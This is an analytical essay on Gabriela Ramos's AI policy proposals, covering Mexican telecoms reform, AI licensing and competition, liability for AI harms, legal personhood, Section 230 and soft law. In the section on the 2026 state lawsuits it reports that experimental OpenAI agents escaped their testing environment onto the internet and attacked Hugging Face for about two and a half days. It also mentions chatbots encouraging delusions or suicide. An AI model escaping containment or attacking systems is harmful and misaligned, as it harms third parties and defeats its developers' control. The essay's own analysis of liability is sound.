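OECD data on mobile plans support Ramos's figure well. The 2012 review came too early to confirm it, but in its second review the OECD (2017) compared the prices of three standard packages of calls and data between 2013 and 2016. Adjusted for purchasing power, the price of the smallest fell from $44.05 to $15.39 a month, or 65 per cent. The medium package fell by 61 per cent and the largest by just over 75 per cent. The OECD's *Broadband country monitoring and evaluation* puts the fall between 2013 and June 2024 at 66 to 83 per cent. By contrast, the cheaper of two fixed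 broadband packages fell by only about 6 per cent between 2013 and 2016.

Only part of the fall in mobile prices was due to the reform, since mobile data was getting cheaper elsewhere too. But Mexican prices fell faster than the OECD average, from above it to below it. "We achieved" also somewhat overstates the OECD's role. Ramos was its chief of staff and presented the 2017 review, according to LatinNews, but Mexican politicians passed the reform and a Mexican regulator enforced it.

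The market remained highly concentrated. Between 2012 and 2016, Telcel's share fell only from 69.9 to 64.9 per cent, while that of its main rival, Telefónica, rose from 19 to 23.3 per cent. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index fell from about 5,300 to about 4,800. Prices still fell by around two-thirds, which suggests that controlling how a dominant firm treats its rivals and letting new competitors in can matter more than cutting its market share.

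Mexico has since abolished the regulator. A constitutional decree of December 2024 ordered the IFT's closure, and a law of July 2025 divided its work between a government ministry and a new commission, the CRT, according to Mexico Business News' *CRT, CNA Launch Joint Review of Telecom Market Dominance*. The commission is part of the ministry (Cruz Zamora, Méndez Bahena and Cruz Hernández, 2026). OECD economists Maravalle and Gonzalez-Pandiella (2026) wrote in *Unlocking Mexico's digital potential* that the loss of independence had raised concerns about how effective and credible supervision would be.

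Competition has weakened too. Telcel's share of the mobile market rose from 54.9 per cent at the end of 2024 to 59.1 per cent as AT&T and Telefónica sold their Mexican businesses (Gutiérrez, *Telcel se acerca otra vez al 60% del mercado móvil*, 2026). AT&T sold to Televisa, the country's dominant broadcaster, for $2 billion (Gutiérrez, *Telcel apunta a ser el único interesado en la licitación*, 2026). AT&T had paid about twice as much for the two operators it bought in 2015. In November 2026 the authorities still had not completed their review of the rules for dominant companies (Martínez, *Regulación de preponderancia en telecomunicaciones es tema pendiente*, 2026).

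The end of the IFT probably does not explain all of this. Mexico also charges some of the highest radio spectrum fees in the OECD, which discourages competitors, and it did so while the IFT existed. Still, the case counts against Ramos's hope that AI policy can outlast individual governments, because the IFT lasted about eleven years even though its independence was written into the constitution.

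### Objections to her remedies

Ramos wants more companies in the AI market, but the licensing agency she proposed could keep them out. If the tests and legal work for a licence cost $10 million, a company with sales of $10 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue on them, while a start-up with sales of $10 million would spend all of its revenue. Established companies may therefore welcome licensing. Microsoft proposed licensing the most general AI models much as governments license telecoms operators, and Ramos included this proposal among "steps in the right direction" in her 2023 paper. But in 2012 the OECD had told Mexico that the country's telecoms licensing kept competitors out.

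She does not address this conflict, but the OECD's advice to Mexico suggests a way to reduce it. Wyckoff recommended that most new operators only have to accept the rules and supply information, with fuller licensing reserved for scarce resources such as spectrum. An AI agency could similarly register most developers and license only those whose systems pose specific, serious dangers. Licensing would still give the few companies able to build such systems some protection from competitors, but the gain in safety may justify that.

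More competition could also make companies less careful. A company that spends three extra months on testing loses more customers if ten rivals are ready to launch than if there are none. Ramos blamed some of AI's risks on a "frantic technological race between economic actors and countries". At VivaTech, Connor Leahy, the founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, argued that spreading power makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. If one man controlled Google, he said, a government could at least find him and put him in prison.

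The usual reply is that common rules take away the advantage of skimping on safety. Airlines compete on fares but must all maintain their aircraft. A monopolist may also be careless, because its dissatisfied customers cannot leave. But common rules work only if someone enforces them, and inspectors can watch five developers much more closely than five hundred. For the most dangerous systems, governments should therefore have working supervision before they encourage many more companies to build them. They have less reason to wait with ordinary applications, such as software for accountants.

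Size can also be efficient. If a model costs $1 billion to train, the cost per user is $100 with 10 million users and $10 with 100 million. Ten companies that each train a similar model spend $10 billion in total and use far more electricity than one company would. Telecoms networks have the same problem, and Mexico dealt with it partly by making the dominant company share its infrastructure, so that rivals did not have to build everything again. Governments could accept a few large cloud providers and require them to serve competing AI developers on fair terms. But somebody would have to decide which terms are fair and check that the providers comply, and smaller countries may have little power over data centres abroad.

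The remaining objection is that governments are bad at choosing where to invest. Even Mazzucato and Valletti, economists who favour public investment, criticised Britain for planning to spend billions on "vaguely defined AI-related initiatives that lack clear objectives". They also cited estimates of AI's effect on productivity growth that range from at most 0.07 percentage points a year to 1.3. A government cannot easily judge what an AI project is worth when experts disagree this much.

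In reply, Mazzucato points to the internet and GPS, both of which began with American public money. These examples were chosen after they had succeeded, so they show that public investment can work, but not how often it does. Governments would limit their losses by setting clear goals and ending funding for projects that miss them. Favouring domestic companies, as Mazzucato and Valletti want Britain to do, could also weaken competition. América Móvil and Televisa are both Mexican, and mobile prices fell most sharply while Mexico was opening the market to foreign competitors.

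## Who answers when AI does harm

Ramos's proposals on licensing, competition and public investment are mostly meant to prevent harm. AI will still harm some people, and she wants them to have legal remedies. She wants governments to judge AI by its outcomes, and her rule in *Where Will GenAI Take Us in the Next Decade* is "If there is harm, there should be compensation."

Ramos often asks for "accountability", a word that covers ethical responsibility, transparency, liability and redress. If a hospital's software wrongly gives a patient low priority, a manager who ignored warnings about the software bears ethical responsibility, whatever a court decides. Transparency means the patient can find out that software was involved and how it reached its result. If the hospital or the developer is liable, it owes the patient compensation, and the patient seeks redress through a complaint or a lawsuit.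 A hospital can be fully transparent and owe nothing, or it can owe compensation that nobody claims because the patient never learns what happened. In the Recommendation, UNESCO's members called transparency necessary for liability rules to work.

Taken literally, Ramos's rule is too broad. When 100 people apply for one job, 99 lose something, and the employer normally owes them nothing. Lawmakers and courts have to decide which harms are wrongful, and whether a company must pay even if it took every reasonable precaution, a standard called strict liability. Ramos addressed neither question, but most of her examples, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, are harms that many countries already prohibit.

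### The rejected job applicant

One of those examples was a person who never gets a job interview because of a biased algorithm. To get compensation, this person must first learn that an algorithm made the decision. At VivaTech, Ramos said that the right to know this was "not there yet".

Since 2018 the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has required organisations to tell people about significant decisions that they make solely by automated means. An employer could try to avoid this rule by having a recruiter click "reject" on every low-scoring candidate and saying that a human decided. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder by ruling that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a hiring score. UNESCO's members had gone further in principle, agreeing that people should know even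 when AI only informs a decision, and should be able to put their case to a member of staff with the power to correct it.

The United States has no general federal right of this kind, although some places, including New York City, require employers to notify candidates. Derek Mobley had to guess whether software had rejected him. He sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). One rejection arrived at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him, according to Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (2026).

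The applicant then needs evidence. One rejection proves very little, and the employer and the software company hold the records of how other candidates fared. An American plaintiff can usually demand those records only after persuading a judge that the claim is plausible, which is difficult without them. European applicants can ask for an explanation of their own result, but not of other applicants' results. In 2012 the Court of Justice heard the case of Galina Meister, a software developer whom a German company had twice turned down without an interview. It held that she had no right to know whether the company had hired somebody else, although a national court could count the company's silence against it.

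Choosing a defendant is also difficult. The employer made the hiring decision, but the developer may be the only one who knows how the program works. American courts have moved in the direction Ramos wants. In 2024 a federal judge allowed Mobley to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In June 2026 a judge ruled that Workday must also face claims that its software had screened out applicants at other companies, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply to it, a position the judge called "odd," according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. None of these rulings establishes that the software was biased.

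Proving cause is harder for one person than for a group. Say a program offers interviews to 30 of every 100 men and 15 of every 100 equally qualified women. Of the 85 women it rejected, 15, or about 18 per cent, would have had interviews if it had treated women like men. Any particular rejected woman would probably have missed out anyway. Discrimination law partly solves this by making the employer explain or justify the pattern once the applicant has shown it.

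Even a successful claim may be worth little. If one interview in five leads to a job, and the job pays $20,000 more than the applicant's current one, her expected loss over a year is about $700. Few lawyers would take a case for that amount, so applicants generally have to sue together or find a public agency to act for them. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to discrimination cases that rest on unequal outcomes alone, which leaves more of these cases to private plaintiffs. Mobley was still arguing about which laws applied three years after he first sued.

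Current law therefore fails the applicant mainly by making discrimination hard to detect and prove. Discrimination is already illegal, and courts are beginning to accept developers as defendants, but most applicants will never reach court. Ramos mentioned a right to know in passing, and it would help them more than her general call for compensation, especially if it came with a right to see how a program had treated other candidates.

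The European Commission proposed a partial solution in 2022, the AI Liability Directive. Under it, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### Whether the developer should pay

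The VivaTech panel argued most sharply over developers' liability. Connor Leahy described manipulative AI-generated material that his parents saw on Facebook and asked why liability laws were "not being applied to model developers". He said that if he released a model that writes malicious software and North Korean hackers downloaded it, he would have "zero liability".

Thomas Wolf, co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download, said he fully disagreed. He asked whether the person who posts a fake photograph on Facebook is responsible, or Adobe, because it built Photoshop. He added that clever people in other countries could build models themselves. Leahy answered that Wolf's business depended on the point being wrong. He said nobody had decided which part of the chain should be liable, and that he was not taking a position on that himself. Another speaker said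 the EU's AI Act was supposed to settle the question.

Ramos accepted that it was difficult to allocate responsibility, but not that the "layers and layers of developers" building on one another's models made it impossible to know "why the boy died". Wolf protested that he had not said that, and later explained that he did not want to absolve everyone. But he argued that a model's maker should not be liable for everything people did with it, because the same model could mass-produce disinformation or help a novelist who was short of ideas.

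Wolf is right about that, but product liability law does not normally require so much. A knife maker is not liable for a stabbing, though it is liable if the handle snaps in normal use. The equivalent question for a model is whether its developer could reasonably have made it safer. Photoshop is also a weak comparison for a chatbot, because a Photoshop user makes the picture step by step, while a chatbot writes a whole answer that its user may not have wanted or expected.

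Ramos rejected an excuse but did not say who should be liable. The Recommendation does not settle this either. UNESCO's members defined "AI actors" to include end-users as well as companies, and agreed that liability should fall on these actors according to their role, a position Leahy and Wolf could both have accepted.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect, even without fault. If the defect lies in a component, such as a model inside an app, the component's maker is liable too, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. If a defective model in an app causes €100,000 of damage and the app's maker is bankrupt, the model's developer may have to pay all of it. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, they will presume that the product was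 defective. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it will cover products that reach the market after that date.

The directive also addresses part of Wolf's concern. It exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for it. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not discrimination alone. The family of the boy in Ramos's example might therefore have a claim, while her job applicant would still have to rely on discrimination law.

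American courts have started to consider similar questions. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product, and she kept Google in the case because the mother accused it of supplying part of the technology. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so neither the product claim nor the claim against Google went before a jury.

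### The state lawsuits of 2026

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states allege that OpenAI presented its products as safe when they were harmful, especially to children. Their examples include chatbots that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted with or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

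The eight October suits are mainly about deception and rest on laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices, Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC*. These laws predate AI, which supports Ramos's view that governments can use what they already have. But the states have to show that what OpenAI sold fell short of what it promised, and a company that promised nothing would be harder to hold liable. Penalties in such cases generally go to the state, so individuals who want compensation have to sue for themselves. Bernard and Hendrix count four such suits filed on the same day and a dozen earlier ones from the same legal group.

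In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents (AI systems that act on their own) got onto the internet during testing and attacked Hugging Face, Wolf's company, for about two and a half days. Nobody on the VivaTech panel had discussed this event. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). In the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI knew its testing environment was flawed. The state is suing under laws against unfair competition and public nuisance.

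The Photoshop defence does not apply here because no customer misused the models. OpenAI had not released them, and it controlled the tests. The case is a good example of the responsibility Leahy wanted, since the developer is the only plausible defendant. California is relying on general laws to establish that responsibility. No court has yet decided whether the allegations against OpenAI are true.

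### AI as a legal person

Ramos told the VivaTech audience that UNESCO's members had decided against giving AI legal personality, the status that allows a company to own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. "They are machines," she said, and mocked the idea of granting legal personality to Sophia, a humanoid robot that Saudi Arabia had made a citizen in 2017. She summed up the decision as "human responsibility", though the Recommendation also allows responsibility to rest with existing legal entities such as companies.

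The idea she rejected had support in the European Parliament, which in 2017 asked the Commission to consider giving the most advanced robots the status of "electronic persons" so that they could pay for any damage they caused. The idea is attractive because a victim could claim from the robot's own fund or insurance without having to find a person at fault.

If an AI system were liable for the harm it caused, it could pay only with what somebody had given it. If a company gave a system $10,000 and it caused $1 million of damage, the victim would recover 1% of the loss and the company would keep the profits. Air Canada tried to avoid liability in a similar way in a small case in 2024. Its chatbot had misinformed a grieving passenger about discounted fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and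 ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

Ramos is right on this point, at least for now. Compulsory insurance can protect victims just as well without pretending that the software is a defendant. But her rule leaves a similar loophole, since a company can still put a risky product in a subsidiary with very little money.

### Section 230 and the newspaper comparison

Ramos said she wanted to eliminate Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Facebook. The section also protects services that remove offensive posts in good faith. It does not protect them from federal criminal law or from most intellectual property claims.

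Ramos objected that newspapers have no such protection. If The Guardian published something false and badly sourced, she said, people could sue it and "they will be closed". This exaggerates how strict the law is, particularly in the United States, where a politician who sues a newspaper must prove that it knew the story was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was.

The comparison also misses the distinction Section 230 makes between what a company publishes itself and what its users post. In the United States, a newspaper is liable for its own articles, in print or online, but Section 230 protects it from liability for readers' comments on its website. Facebook is likewise liable for what it writes itself. Newspaper editors choose each article before publication, which no platform could do for every post. Congress was also responding to a 1995 ruling in which a New York court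 treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher, partly because it moderated its message boards. That gave other services a reason not to moderate at all. Repeal could bring that problem back, or lead platforms to delete anything that might get them sued.

Ramos has a better case where platforms do more than host posts. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, and allowed a mother to sue over a video challenge that had killed her ten-year-old daughter. In March 2026 a California jury held Meta and YouTube liable for a young woman's addiction to social media, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*. Both cases went ahead with Section 230 in force, so courts can narrow its protection without repeal.

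Section 230 probably does not protect text that a model writes itself. As Semafor pointed out in August 2025, the answer to a user's question comes from the company's own servers. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, two of the law's original sponsors, have said that it does not cover generative AI. Plaintiffs in one suit against OpenAI still expect the company to claim immunity, according to Best Law Firms. A company could argue that a model only rearranges what other people wrote, which is plausible when a chatbot quotes a web page but weak when it composes advice for a particular user. Repealing Section 230 would therefore change much more for social media than for the chatbots the panel had met to discuss.

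### Voluntary commitments and binding law

At UNESCO, Ramos had no power to create the legal duties she called for. Under the voluntary Recommendation, member states agreed to investigate harms and provide redress. They also agreed to introduce liability rules "where necessary", but each government decides when they are necessary. An injured person cannot sue under the Recommendation.

Her work with companies also relied on voluntary commitments. In 2023 Ramos wrote that industry self-regulation was "not sufficient", but in the same paper she welcomed a business council, led by Microsoft, that was to put UNESCO's standard into practice. In February 2024 eight companies, including Microsoft, Mastercard and Salesforce, signed an agreement with UNESCO to apply the Recommendation. UNESCO cannot fine a company that breaks the agreement, so the arrangement is still self-regulation, although it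 is more public than most. But a binding treaty would have taken years, and many of the 193 governments would probably have refused to join it.

Her best defence is that soft law, meaning standards without legal force, often prepares the way for hard law. UNESCO's members expected this, writing that new norms "can mature into best practices, laws and regulations". The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, for example, was not a treaty, but two binding covenants based on it came into force in 1976. Twenty-eight years would be a long time to wait for binding rules on AI. At the UN, soft law on AI has so far mostly led to more soft law. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the Recommendation as part of the foundation for later UN work, including a global dialogue that first met in July 2026 and an international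 scientific panel. Neither can make binding rules.

Training judges may be a quicker route, because a judge who understands AI systems can give a remedy without waiting for new legislation. Tawfik Jelassi, who ran UNESCO's communication and information work, wrote in 2023 that the organization had trained more than 5,400 people in judicial systems to deal with AI. He pointed out that courts and regulators were already applying existing law. A Brazilian court had fined a metro line over billboards meant to read passengers' emotions, and Italy's data protection authority had fined a food delivery company for managing its riders with a discriminatory algorithm.

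Critics of soft law worry that it replaces legislation. A government can endorse the Recommendation and do nothing more, and a company can cite its place on a UNESCO council when legislators propose stricter duties. The EU withdrew its AI liability proposal while voluntary initiatives were multiplying, which fits this account, but there is no good evidence that the initiatives caused the withdrawal.

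Political support for UNESCO's approach has also weakened. In 2023 Ramos called the return of the United States to the agency "perhaps most striking" among the signs of momentum, and quoted the Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, on the importance of being at the table. In July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the country would leave again on 31 December 2026. This makes little difference to American law, since the Recommendation never bound the United States, which was not a member when UNESCO adopted it. But it shows that Ramos was relying on one administration's policy, which is the weakness she warned about in national AI strategies.

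American states have found a way to give some voluntary promises legal force. In their October complaints, they cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research as evidence that it misled the public, Bernard and Hendrix report. Promises to UNESCO could in principle be used as evidence in the same way, but a court would have much more trouble deciding whether a company had kept a promise to respect human dignity than checking how much computing power it spent on safety.
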